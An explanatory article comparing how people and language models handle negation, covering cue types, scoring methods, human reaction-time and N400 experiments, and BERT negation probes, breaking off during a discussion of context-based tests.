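# Negation in language models: how "not", "never" and "no" affect models and people

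## What negation does to a sentence, and how its understanding is tested

Negation is how a language denies or reverses something. For example, "a robin is not a bird" denies that a robin is a bird. Every human language has negation, which can be a separate word (English "not"), an inflection (Japanese "-na-") or a verb (Finnish "ei"). *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts that found negation in over 28% of sentences from books and 27% of sentences from conversations.

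Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors with negation that look odd to people. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which a model may answer "Madrid". But people have trouble with negation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) quotes Geurts's remark that negative expressions "take longer to process, cause more errors, and are harder to retain". Showing that "not" harms models more than people therefore requires comparing the two, and a list of model mistakes is not enough.

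### Negation cues and their scope

A negation cue is the word, prefix or phrase that expresses negation. In logic, negation swaps true and false. "A robin is a bird" is true, so "a robin is not a bird" is false, and a reader who overlooks the "not" will wrongly judge the second sentence true.

The number of alternatives a negated sentence leaves open depends on what it denies. Orenes (2021), in *“Looking at” Negation*, separates two-valued descriptions from many-valued ones. "The door is not open" leaves one alternative, a closed door. "The dress is not red" leaves green, blue, black and every other color, unless the context has already narrowed the choice to red or green. This matters when writing test questions, because "the door is not open, so it is..." has one expected answer and "the dress is not red, so it is..." has dozens. "A teapot" is, strictly speaking, a correct reply to the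 question about Spain, but most people would expect another city. *Linguistic issues behind visual question answering* reports the argument by Kruszewski and colleagues that "not" in conversation picks out a set of plausible alternatives rather than everything else in the world.

Negation is narrower than contradiction. "She was born in France" and "she was born in Italy" cannot both be true, but the second is not the negation of the first, because both are false if she was born in Japan. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests this distinction by asking a model to pick the true negation of a sentence from among close but incorrect alternatives.

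Tan and Blanco sort negation cues into single-word cues ("not", "never", "without"), multi-word cues ("no longer", "rather than") and affixal cues, which are parts of words ("impossible", "careless"). Of the 214 cues on their list, 167 are affixal, 36 single-word and 11 multi-word. Similar spellings complicate the sorting. The initial "a" is a negative prefix in "atypical", but "absence" is a cue as a whole word, and "attention" is not a cue.

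Affixes also tend to mean more than "not". Someone who is not happy may be in a neutral mood, but "unhappy" rules that out. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls "happy" and "unhappy" contraries, meaning that a person can be neither but cannot be both. For this reason, So and colleagues class "unhappy" as a contradiction of "happy" rather than its negation. Other test builders count every "un-" as a negation cue, so two tests of "negation" may cover rather different material.

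The scope of a cue is the part of the sentence that it applies to, and word order does not always determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "She didn't marry him because he's poor", which can mean either that his poverty is why she didn't marry him or that she married him for some other reason. In speech, intonation usually makes one reading easier to hear, but written tests lack this clue.

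A reader who merely spots the word "not" can also misjudge its scope, even when the scope is clear. In "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", the cue negates only the part about the meeting. The negation of the whole sentence "he submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of the two.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the system chooses a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. It answers questions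 the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it.

Masked models, of which BERT is the best known, are trained instead to predict a hidden word in a sentence from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin). Much of the early work on negation used BERT, with items such as "A robin is not a" followed by a hidden word.

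*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "not" with ordinary factual recall. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" a more likely prediction, and a model can simply add up the evidence. "Not" provides no such evidence alone and has an effect only in combination with whatever it negates, which might make it harder for a model to handle. A related difficulty, which So and colleagues point out, is that "not good" appears in much the same contexts as "good", so a system that learns meaning from context may represent the two as similar.

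Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues a text but has had no special practice in doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains the model further on many questions and requests paired with suitable responses. Jurafsky and Martin list two later stages, training on people's preferences between responses and training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Chatbots now in public use have had this kind of further training, but BERT had none, so a weakness in BERT is at most a reason to test newer systems for the same weakness.

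### Four ways to score a test of negation

Most tests pair each affirmative item with a negated version that differs only in the cue. The accuracy gap is accuracy on the affirmative items minus accuracy on the negated ones. If a model gets nine of ten affirmative questions right and six of the ten negated versions, the gap is 30 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues used 648 such pairs, with prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt, they checked which of two candidate words the model preferred, such as "frog" or "mammal". The untuned base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred the right word in 95.2% of affirmative prompts and 50.5% of negated ones, which is about what random guessing would give. If "not" had made no difference to the model's choices, it would have scored only 4.8% on the negated prompts, because the right word in one version is the wrong word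 in the other.

Sensitivity measures this partial effect as the share of pairs in which negation shifts the model's preference in the right direction, even if the top answer stays wrong. For example, with invented figures, a model might give "frog" 40% and "mammal" 1% after the affirmative prompt, then "frog" 20% and "mammal" 10% after the negated one. "Frog" is still the top answer, so the negated answer counts as an error. But the odds against "mammal" have fallen from 40 to 1 down to 2 to 1, so the pair counts as a success for sensitivity. Llama 3.1 scored 97.4% on this measure, on the same pairs that gave 50.5% accuracy. High sensitivity shows that the model responds to the negation, but even a tiny shift gets full credit, and the shift doesn't help a user who still receives the wrong answer.

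The answer change rate is the percentage of a model's correct answers to affirmative questions that change in meaning when the questions are negated. If a model gets six of ten capitals right, and then gives a different city for three of those six when the question contains "not", its answer change rate is 50%. "Madrid" and "the city of Madrid" count as the same answer. The measure leaves out questions that the model first got wrong, so ignorance of geography does not count as trouble with negation. A changed answer can still be wrong. Asked "Which is not an official language of Switzerland?", a model could change its answer from "German" to "French", which is also an official language, and the change would count. For this reason, in one of their six sources, Yoon and colleagues kept only questions with a single correct answer.

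Group consistency is stricter, because a model earns credit only if it answers a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. For *CONDAQA*, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) paid workers to rewrite each passage in three ways: rephrasing the negated statement, changing the scope of the negation, and removing the negation. In a small example of this design, the original sentence is "The museum is not open on Mondays" and the question is whether a visitor can see the paintings on a Monday. The correct answer is no for the original and for the paraphrase, "The museum is closed on Mondays". It is yes for the change of scope, "The museum is open on Mondays, but not its café", and for the affirmative edit, "The museum is open on Mondays".

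This prevents guessing from scoring well. In CondaQA, a program that always gave the most common answer reached 47.75% accuracy but only 1.35% group consistency. But group consistency also magnifies ordinary differences in skill. If errors were random, a reader who was right 90% of the time on each passage would get all four right about 66% of the time, and a reader who was right 70% of the time would do so about 24% of the time. A 20-point difference in accuracy would become a 42-point difference in consistency, even if negation played no special part.

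### The comparison as a difference in gaps

The claim that negation harms models more than people concerns two accuracy gaps measured on the same items:

difference in gaps = (model's affirmative accuracy − model's negated accuracy) − (people's affirmative accuracy − people's negated accuracy)

A positive number means that negation lowers the model's score more. A model can score low on negated questions without getting a positive number, as the following invented numbers show.

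| Invented test | Who answers | Affirmative | Negated | Accuracy gap | Difference in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | People | 97% | 91% | 6 points | |
| Easy questions | Model | 94% | 70% | 24 points | 18 points |
| Hard questions | People | 90% | 85% | 5 points | |
| Hard questions | Model | 58% | 54% | 4 points | −1 point |

On the easy questions, negation lowers accuracy for both people and the model, but the model loses four times as much, which supports the claim that negation affects it more than people. On the hard questions, the model trails people by 32 points on the affirmative versions and 31 on the negated ones, so the questions are too hard for it with or without "not". A study that reported only the negated results could easily present the hard test as the stronger evidence, because the gap there is 31 points, compared with 21 on the easy test.

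The difference in gaps has its own weakness, because it depends on how much the model knows. On yes/no questions where "not" reverses the right answer, a model that ignores the word completely and gets 95% of the affirmative versions right will get 5% of the negated ones right, a gap of 90 points. A model that also ignores "not" but gets 58% of the affirmative versions right will get 42% of the negated ones right, a gap of 16 points. Both models have the same fault, but the gap is nearly six times as large for the better-informed one. The measure is easiest to interpret when people and models do about equally well on the affirmative versions.

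A test of negation also requires the person who writes a question and whoever answers it to interpret it the same way. English speakers often answer a negative yes/no question such as "Isn't it raining?" as if it were affirmative, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that some negated wordings can sound as if the answer should be yes. A grader using an answer key based on strict logic would mark a reply wrong even if it answered the question as people ordinarily mean it.

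### Speed, brain responses and final answers

Much of the evidence on people comes from psychologists measuring how long they take, where they look, or how their brains respond within a fraction of a second. One such brain response, the N400, occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is less expected. These measures can reveal difficulty with negation that accuracy scores miss. For example, a person who needs an extra half second for "the door is not open" but then points to the closed door shows no accuracy gap.

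Eye movements can reveal the order in which people process a sentence, which a question asked afterwards would miss. Orenes played Spanish students sentences such as "Because he was not hungry, he did not order a salad" while a screen showed the words "salad", "no salad", "soup" and "no soup". The students looked at "no salad" very early and at "soup", the thing he might have ordered instead, much later. Orenes concludes that people take in the negation at once but need time to work out the alternative.

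A model's next-word probabilities are closer to a person's early expectations than to a considered answer. If a model gives "bird" a high probability after "a robin is not a", that should be compared with how strongly people expect "bird" at that point, not with whether they would call the finished sentence true. Human reaction times are harder to compare with a model's behavior. A model that predicts one word does roughly the same computation whether or not the sentence contains "not", so there is no delay to measure. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can write more for a negated question, but there is no fixed way to convert the extra words into milliseconds.

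## How people process negated sentences

In the 1950s the psychologist Peter Wason began timing people as they judged statements, and found that they took longer over negative ones, such as "Seven is not an even number", than over affirmative ones. Many later experimenters found the same, as Hald, Hocking and colleagues recount in *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences* (2013).

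Much of the later work uses a task that Herbert Clark and William Chase published in 1972. A person sees a star above a plus sign, or a plus sign above a star, along with a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus", and answers true or false. The task requires no outside knowledge and every sentence uses the same few words, so differences in response time come mainly from the form of the sentence.

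### The extra time and the extra errors

MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, timed reading and judging separately. Their 70 students read each sentence for as long as they wanted, pressed a key, and half a second later saw the picture without the sentence. Each student did this 128 times, not counting practice.

The students spent an average of 1.58 seconds on an affirmative sentence and 2.20 seconds on a negated one. Part of that difference is the time it takes to read one more word. But students were also slower after the sentence had left the screen, taking 1.18 seconds to judge the picture after a negated sentence and 0.87 seconds after an affirmative one. By comparison, replacing "above" with "below" added about 0.06 seconds to the judgment.

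Each sentence in this table was paired with a picture of a star above a plus. The times measure only how long people took to judge the picture, and the last two columns give the predictions of two theories.

| Sentence | Correct answer | Time to judge | Errors | Changes of answer (Clark and Chase) | Comparisons (Carpenter and Just) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | True | 773 ms | 7.0% | 0 | K |
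| The plus is above the star | False | 972 ms | 7.9% | 1 | K + 1 |
| The star is not above the plus | False | 1,195 ms | 9.8% | 1 | K + 4 |
| The plus is not above the star | True | 1,172 ms | 13.2% | 2 | K + 5 |

Negation raised the error rate by 4 points on average, by about 6 points when the right answer was "true" and about 2 when it was "false".

### Why true negatives are hard

With affirmative sentences, people are quicker to say "true" than "false". With negated sentences that advantage often disappears, and in many experiments it reverses.

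*The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (Rück, Dudschig and colleagues, 2021) describes Clark and Chase's explanation, in which a person turns the sentence and the picture into the same kind of mental code and compares the two piece by piece. The answer starts as "true", and every mismatch switches it. Suppose the picture shows a star above a plus and the sentence is "The plus is not above the star". The part without the "not", "the plus is above the star", doesn't match the picture, so the answer switches to "false". The "not" has no counterpart in the picture either, so the answer switches back to "true". For "The star is not above the plus", the part without the "not" matches, and only the "not" causes a switch. The true sentence therefore takes two switches, one more than the false sentence.

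In 1975 Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just turned this idea into a count of comparisons. In their model, people start comparing again from the beginning after each mismatch. If a true affirmative sentence needs K comparisons, a false affirmative needs K + 1, a false negative K + 4 and a true negative K + 5. The model fits the data of MacLeod and colleagues fairly well. Each additional comparison corresponded to about 80 milliseconds, and the number of comparisons explained 89% of the variation between the four kinds of sentence. But the model predicts that true negatives are the slowest, and on average students judged them slightly faster than false negatives, though with more errors.

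The average combined two groups of students. Response times followed the model closely in the larger group but not in the smaller one, whose members scored much higher on a test of spatial ability. These students seem to have converted "the plus is not above the star" into a mental picture of a star above a plus, then checked whether it matched the real picture. In their abstract, as reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Clark and Chase list conversion of "isn't above" into "is below" among the explanations that their four experiments excluded. Such conversion may have been rare in their experiments, but it clearly happens in others.

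Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Negative Sentences*, call the two methods the two-step and the one-step procedure and list the conditions that favor each, one of which is time. When Tversky (1975) showed the sentence and picture together, the results had the two-step pattern. When the sentence came five seconds earlier, people judged negated sentences as fast as affirmative ones, and only the difference between true and false sentences remained. People had already converted the negated sentences before the picture appeared. In a later experiment with timed reading, the participants who showed no delay at the picture had spent much longer reading the negated sentences.

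The number of alternatives matters too. "The star is not above the plus" is easy to convert to "The star is below the plus" only if those are the only two possible arrangements. When Kroll and Corrigan mixed in pictures with the two symbols side by side, fewer people used the one-step procedure.

All these times come from people checking sentences against pictures, which is not quite the same as understanding them. Tanenhaus and colleagues, in *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, objected that the models at best describe how people verify sentences "that they have already understood". The objection has force, but the verification task can't account for all of negation's effects. Rück and colleagues describe an experiment in which people only had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the two objects in a picture. Negation still changed the effect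 of truth on response times, even though truth was irrelevant to the answer.

### The N400 and "a robin is not a tree"

Brain recordings offer a way to look at the moment of reading itself. The N400 appears in the voltage at the scalp, most strongly toward the back of the head, and every content word produces one. Its discoverers found a large N400 at the last word of "He spread the warm bread with socks". Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, explain that the response shrinks as a word's cloze probability rises. The cloze probability is the share of people who supply that word when they complete the sentence themselves. The N400 also grows with a word's surprisal, which is defined as

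surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

With base-2 logarithms, a word with a one-in-two chance of coming next has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10. Language models compute this kind of probability, so researchers later gave them the same sentences.

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) ran the best-known experiment on negation and the N400, reported in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*. Participants saw sentences in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and pressed a key to say whether each was true. The researchers measured the brain response to the last part.

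They used "not" to separate a sentence's truth from how closely its words are related, since the two normally go together. "A robin is a tree" is false, and its two nouns are also only weakly related, so either could explain a large N400 to "tree". Adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence but leaves its nouns the same. "A robin is not a tree" is true, while "A robin is not a bird", whose nouns are closely related, is false. If the N400 depended on truth, "bird" should produce the larger response in these negated sentences.

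In affirmative sentences, the false ending ("a robin is a tree") produced the more negative voltage from about 250 to 450 milliseconds after the word appeared, but in negated sentences the true ending did ("a robin is not a tree"). Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers first take in the proposition without its negation and deal with the denial afterwards.

Participants judged each sentence after reading it, and the brain response came before that judgment. They did not end up believing that a robin is not a bird. Herbert and Kübler (2011), in *Dogs Cannot Bark*, tested similar sentences by asking 39 adults to rate whether statements such as "dogs cannot bark" and "dogs cannot speak" were true. The adults rated both the true and the false statements correctly. So the same kind of sentence can produce an early brain response that doesn't reflect the "not" and a final answer that does.

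The early response may partly reflect the choice of words, since robins and trees are very different things. Haase and colleagues tested more closely related words, in German sentences like "George Clooney is not an actor" and "George Clooney is not a singer". In affirmative sentences, the false profession ("singer") produced the larger N400, as expected. In negated sentences, "singer" made the sentence true but still tended to produce the larger response, although the difference was not statistically significant. Unrelated words probably exaggerated the original effect, but even with related words, the response was not larger for false negated sentences than for true ones.

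Reading the negation early doesn't seem to help either. Dudschig and colleagues compared statements that zebras, ladybirds or thoughts are stripy, and in one version put the negation at the beginning ("It is not true that..."). "Ladybirds" and "thoughts" led to a larger N400 than "zebras", with or without the negation.

Wiswede and colleagues, whose work Haase and colleagues review, found a later brain response that distinguished false from true sentences. It appeared 500 to 800 milliseconds after the last word in affirmative sentences and 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after it in negated ones. Only the group whose task included judging truth showed this response, so readers may not check whether a sentence is true unless they have a reason to.

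In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, Lüdtke and colleagues report showing people a sentence followed by a picture. When the delay was 250 milliseconds, the brain response to the picture depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the object shown, so "no ghost" prepared people for a picture of a ghost as well as "ghost" did. When the delay was 1,500 milliseconds, according to Herbert and Kübler, a brain response called the N400 depended on whether the negated sentence was true. It thus appears to take between 250 and 1,500 milliseconds before negation determines what a reader expects to see.

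### When "not" is a natural thing to say

Wason argued that people mainly use negation to deny something that somebody might believe, which psychologists call plausible denial. "The bus wasn't late this morning" makes sense from a commuter whose bus is usually late, but "A robin is not a tree" is odd because nobody supposed that it was. Experiments that use sentences like the one about the robin may therefore measure people's difficulty with strange sentences rather than with negation.

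In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) compared negated sentences that gave a reason for the negation with ones that didn't. Some gave a reason, such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous and often good fun." People think of scuba diving as dangerous, and "with proper equipment" prepares the reader for a denial. Others gave no reason, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous and used worldwide for security." Each example had affirmative and negated versions, with either "safe" or "dangerous" as the critical word, so some versions were true and others false.

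Among the unprepared sentences, true affirmatives gave a smaller N400 than the other three kinds, and truth made no difference to the response when the sentence was negated. Among the prepared sentences, false ones gave a larger N400 than true ones, with or without negation. For example, "scuba diving isn't very safe" gave a larger N400 than "scuba diving isn't very dangerous". The brain can therefore take account of "not" within about 400 milliseconds of the word it affects, so negation doesn't always have to wait for a later stage of processing.

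The prepared sentences also differ in how predictable their endings are. Most readers can guess the next word after "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very", but not after "A robin is not a", because almost any noun would make that sentence true. Nieuwland tested this with sentences whose cloze probabilities he controlled. Truth had the same effect in negated and affirmative sentences when the ending was predictable, but the older pattern returned when the ending was hard to predict. On this interpretation, readers use "not" early if it helps them narrow down what comes next, and otherwise their response mostly reflects how well the words go together.

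Predictability helps less with people's final judgments. Rück and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of shapes, such as a blue circle and a red square, with sentences such as "The circle is not red". Circles have no special connection with blue, so learned associations between words could not explain the results. The researchers had also measured how often people completing the sentences supplied the true negated ending, which ranged from 83.5% in the most predictable set to 9% in the least predictable. People were slower and less accurate on negated sentences overall, and they made more errors on true negated sentences than on false ones at every level of predictability.

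Rück and colleagues suggest that predictability or word associations may account for the N400, while the response times may reflect the work of reaching a verdict. They also warn of circular reasoning in the N400 research, because some experimenters use the N400 to test whether people take in a negation immediately, while others assume that they do and test whether the N400 reflects it.

Wang and colleagues changed the context with a question. After one of two questions, participants saw a picture of two fruits, one peeled and one not. The reply to "Is the banana peeled?" was "It isn't", and the reply to "Which one isn't peeled?" was "The banana". Both replies mean that the banana is not peeled, but only the first question gives the reader a reason to think of a peeled one.

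Of the 57 people in the analysis, 34 showed the two-step pattern after the first kind of question, and the same 34 did not show it after the second kind. Context clearly changes how a person does the task. But negated replies still took about a quarter longer than affirmative ones after the second kind of question. Orenes lists some experiments in which a suitable context made negated sentences as quick as affirmative ones or quicker, and others in which a delay remained. Whether context can remove the delay entirely probably depends on the sentence and the task.

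### Three accounts of the extra work

According to the two-step account, a reader of "the door is not open" first imagines an open door, then replaces that image with one of a closed door. In the strict version of the account, the reader cannot skip the first step.

Some of the best evidence that people first process the idea being negated comes from experiments with short phrases. Dudschig and Kaup gave people the phrases "not left" and "not right", which meant pressing the opposite key. Recordings over the motor areas of the brain showed that "not left" first activated the side that controls the left hand and only then the side that controls the right (described in *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation*, Beltrán, Morera and colleagues, 2019). In an experiment by Deutsch (cited in Kaup, 2006), "no war" prepared people for unpleasant words just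 as "a war" did, and "no party" prepared them for pleasant ones.

Evidence from eye movements is less clear. In an experiment that Orenes describes, people heard that a figure could be blue or yellow, and then that it was not blue. They looked toward the yellow figure after about 1.5 seconds, with no earlier increase in looks toward the blue one. When the figure could have been any of four colors, they looked at blue first, from about 400 to 500 milliseconds. The two-color result is evidence against the idea that people must first imagine the blue figure to understand "not blue", although they might have imagined it already, or too briefly for their eyes to move.

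Measurements of grip strength support the same conclusion. When people holding a force sensor heard "Fiona lifts the dumbbells", their grip began to tighten about 200 milliseconds after the verb. When they heard "Fiona doesn't lift the dumbbells", their grip stayed at its starting level throughout, so the measurements gave no evidence that they first imagined the lifting.

The fusion account makes an exception for cases with only two possibilities. It holds that readers combine "not" and "open" directly into "closed", and need to imagine the denied situation only when the alternative is unclear, as with "the dress is not red". This fits the students who converted "not above" into "below". It also fits a first experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people judged sentences about peeled and unpeeled fruit with no question beforehand. Negated sentences took longer to judge, but the average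 results did not show the two-step pattern.

*Can We Prepare to Negate?* (Dudschig and Kaup, 2020) used a task that should have favored the fusion account. The researchers showed 20 people the German word for "not" or "now", then, after a pause, "left" or "right". There were only two possible answers, so anyone who saw "not" could get ready to reverse whatever came next. The pause varied from a tenth of a second to a second and a half. People responded in 525 milliseconds on average after "now" and 645 after "not", and longer pauses did not reliably reduce this difference. People seem to have been unable to start reversing until they knew what to reverse. The result counts against the fusion account but doesn't refute it, because the experiment was small and the account allows preparation to help without strictly requiring that it does.

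Pragmatic accounts focus on why people say "not". Wang and colleagues argue that listeners always work out both what a sentence means and what prompted the speaker to say it. A negated sentence with no context suggests that somebody thought the opposite, so listeners think of the denied situation as part of the likely background. This explains the scuba-diving results and why the same people change their method when the question changes. That change would be hard to explain if understanding "not" always required imagining the denied situation.

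Wondering why a speaker chose to deny something can't easily explain delays outside conversation. Dudschig and Kaup repeated their experiment without a speaker or a sentence, using a tick or a cross followed by an arrow. The cross still slowed people down, from 472 to 527 milliseconds. This delay of 55 milliseconds is less than half the 120 that "not" had added. The two experiments used different groups and materials, but the results would fit a mixture of causes, in which reversing any instruction takes some time and processing negation in language takes more.

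Other research examines what happens to the denied idea. Beltrán and colleagues had 27 students read affirmative and negated sentences while they responded to one colored circle and held back their response to another. Holding back a movement normally strengthens a slow brain rhythm called theta. Negated sentences altered this effect, whether they were about actions, such as cutting bread, or wishes. The researchers conclude that "not" draws on the same general system that people use to stop themselves from acting. That system could suppress a denied idea after it has formed or keep it from forming, so the result is compatible with people processing negation in either one step or two.

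In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024), Zuanazzi and colleagues tested whether "not" turns "good" into "bad" in the brain or only weakens it. They recorded magnetic signals from people's brains as they read phrases such as "not good", and trained a program to identify the kind of adjective from the signals. If "not" turned "good" into "bad", the program should have confused the two in negated phrases. Instead, it still identified the original adjective better than chance, though less accurately than in affirmative phrases. People's ratings of the phrases started close to the affirmative meaning, then moved toward the opposite without quite reaching it. This is a reasonable way to understand "not good", since someone who calls a film "not good" hasn't gone as far as calling it bad. A weakened "good" in the brain is therefore not necessarily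 a failure to process the negation.

None of the three accounts explains all of these findings. The strict two-step version looks too strong, because readers sometimes take in a negation immediately and sometimes show no trace of the denied situation. The fusion account predicts less difficulty with "not left" than people have. The pragmatic account best explains the effects of context but doesn't explain all of the delay. A plausible compromise is that people often think of what is denied, especially when the context doesn't suggest an alternative, but can understand the sentence without doing so.

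### The size of the human accuracy gap

The final answers matter most for a comparison with language models. Three of the experiments report accuracy or error rates, from which we can calculate an accuracy gap.

| Experiment | Material | Affirmative | Negated | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLeod and colleagues | Star and plus | 92.6% | 88.5% | 4 points |
| Dudschig and Kaup | "Now left" and "not left" | 96.8% | 93.8% | 3 points |
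| Wang and colleagues | Fruit, after a question | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

All three experiments measured speed, so these scores come from people in a hurry. The students who saw the star and plus, for example, were told to answer as quickly as they could while avoiding errors. People who can take their time would probably make fewer mistakes on such short sentences. But the material is very easy, and these figures can't show how large the gap would be for a long passage or a question that requires several steps of reasoning.

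The choice of participants also affects the figures. Wang and colleagues excluded 7 of their 64 volunteers for scoring below 80%. This rule would exclude anyone who ignored every "not", since they would score about 50% overall. That is sensible in research on response times, where inattentive people's answers are of little use, but it favors people in a comparison with models unless the model's worst runs are also discarded. MacLeod and colleagues kept all 70 of their students and still found a gap of only 4 points.

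In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the form of the question determined whether most participants showed the two-step pattern in their response times, but it had no reliable effect on their accuracy. Participants were less accurate on the negated replies after both kinds of question.

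## Word-prediction tests built on human experiments

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT with nouns from a psychology experiment that Fischler and colleagues had run on people. She hid the last word of sentences such as "A robin is not a bird", and BERT preferred the false ending to the true one in every negated sentence. Later researchers reproduced the result, and most of the debate since then has been about how to interpret it.

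### BERT's answers about robins and hammers

Ettinger used 18 nouns, such as "robin", "daisy" and "hammer". Each noun had an affirmative and a negated sentence, and each sentence could end with the noun's own category ("bird" for "robin") or a different one ("tree"). An answer was correct if BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. Ettinger put a period after the hidden word so that BERT would predict a final word rather than the start of a longer phrase.

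The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger has 340 million. Both gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in all 18 affirmative sentences and in none of the 18 negated ones.

In every affirmative sentence, the right category was among BERT's five most likely words, so a lack of information about birds and tools doesn't explain the errors. When the category wasn't ranked first, the top word was the noun itself, as in "A daisy is a daisy". After "A robin is not a", the larger BERT's five most likely words were, in order, "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

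BERT did respond to other short words. Its predictions nearly always began with a consonant after "a" and with a vowel after "an". "An" rules out most of the vocabulary, but "not" in "A robin is not a" rules out very little. Ettinger suggests that a system trained only to predict words learns to use whatever helps with prediction, and that "not" often doesn't help.

A score of 0% means that BERT preferred the false ending every time, but its predictions could still have been highly sensitive to "not".

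Ettinger also tested BERT on 16 contexts from Nieuwland and Kuperberg, half of them natural things to say and half less natural. On natural sentences such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", the larger BERT preferred the true ending in all eight negated versions and six of the eight affirmative ones. On less natural sentences such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very", it preferred the true ending in none of the eight negated versions and six of the eight affirmative ones.

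This looks like the human pattern, in which "not" is easier to process when there is a reason to say it. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself was the cause and thinks sentences like the natural ones were probably more common in BERT's training text. BERT's other predictions support that doubt. The larger BERT's five most likely next words included both "difficult" and "easy" after "quitting is very" and also after "quitting isn't very".

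In a group of eight sentences, one sentence changes the score by 12.5 points. The collection is smaller than its name suggests. The preprint called it NEG-88, for 72 combinations of a simple sentence and an ending plus the 16 contexts. The published version, *What BERT Is Not* (2020), counts the 16 contexts as 64 combinations and uses the name NEG-136. Both versions report the same percentages.

### Negated facts

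Kassner and Schütze (2019) tried the idea on a much larger scale in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They started from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences about facts, and inserted "not" or a similar word to make 42,867 negated sentences. They gave the original and negated sentences to the two sizes of BERT, two versions of an earlier model called ELMo, and Transformer-XL, which predicts text from left to right.

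The larger BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It also predicted that Platonism is not named after Plato.

Kassner and Schütze measured how often a model's most likely word stayed the same when they added the negation. They also calculated a rank correlation, which compares how the model ranks possible words with and without the negation. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

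| Source of the sentences | Number | Same top word, larger BERT | Rank correlation, larger BERT | Same top word, larger ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places of birth | 2,937 | 20.1% | 0.88 | 22.9% |
| Wikidata, one-to-one facts such as capitals | 937 | 22.7% | 0.47 | 56.5% |
| Wikidata, many subjects sharing an answer | 20,006 | 45.0% | 0.85 | 89.4% |
| Wikidata, several answers possible | 13,096 | 54.2% | 0.89 | 80.5% |
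| Common-sense statements | 2,996 | 31.3% | 0.89 | 53.5% |
| Reworded quiz-style questions | 305 | 41.9% | 0.87 | 53.1% |

High correlations could mean that a model ranks words in much the same order for any sentence of a given type. To check, Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of affirmative sentences with different answers, such as one about Einstein's birthplace and one about Newton's. In most of the collections, predictions for these pairs were less correlated than predictions for an affirmative sentence and its negation, so changing the subject usually altered the predictions more than adding "not" did.

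The overlap in top words is harder to interpret, because it is not an error rate. If a model wrongly completes "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" with "Kiev" (the right answer is Moscow) and gives "Kiev" again for the negated version, the overlap counts against it, although the negated sentence is true. A low overlap can also mislead. For dates of birth, the larger BERT repeated its top word only 0.3% of the time, but its predictions for the negated sentences were often nonsense. A few changes did make sense. After "The capital of X is not", BERT predicted words such as "known" and "listed", which follow that phrase more often in real text than the name of another city does.

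Kassner and Schütze suspected that models do badly because negated sentences are rare in their training text. They trained a new copy of the smaller BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The language had 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposites, so that anything "good" was also "not bad". The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had trained on but only about 20% of new ones, which required it to connect "good" with "not bad" or the reverse. More negated text alone would therefore probably not have fixed BERT's errors with negation. But when the researchers trained the model further to label these very simple sentences true or false, it got every new one right.

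### Whether missing context explains the errors

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object that "Birds cannot fly" is sometimes a sensible statement. Someone looking at ostriches might say it about those birds, and a student might see it as a wrong option in an exam. People who read the sentence without context assume it is about birds in general. On this view, BERT may be wrong because it fails to guess the context, not because it fails to process "cannot".

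Their test therefore provides that context. One item begins "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw" and continues "However, she does like to", followed by a hidden word, which could be almost any verb except "draw". The researchers chose "draw" because it was the model's top prediction for what a printer called Jessica likes to do, which made it a likely mistake. In the affirmative items, the person tries to do the activity as often as possible, so repeating the verb is acceptable, though not required.

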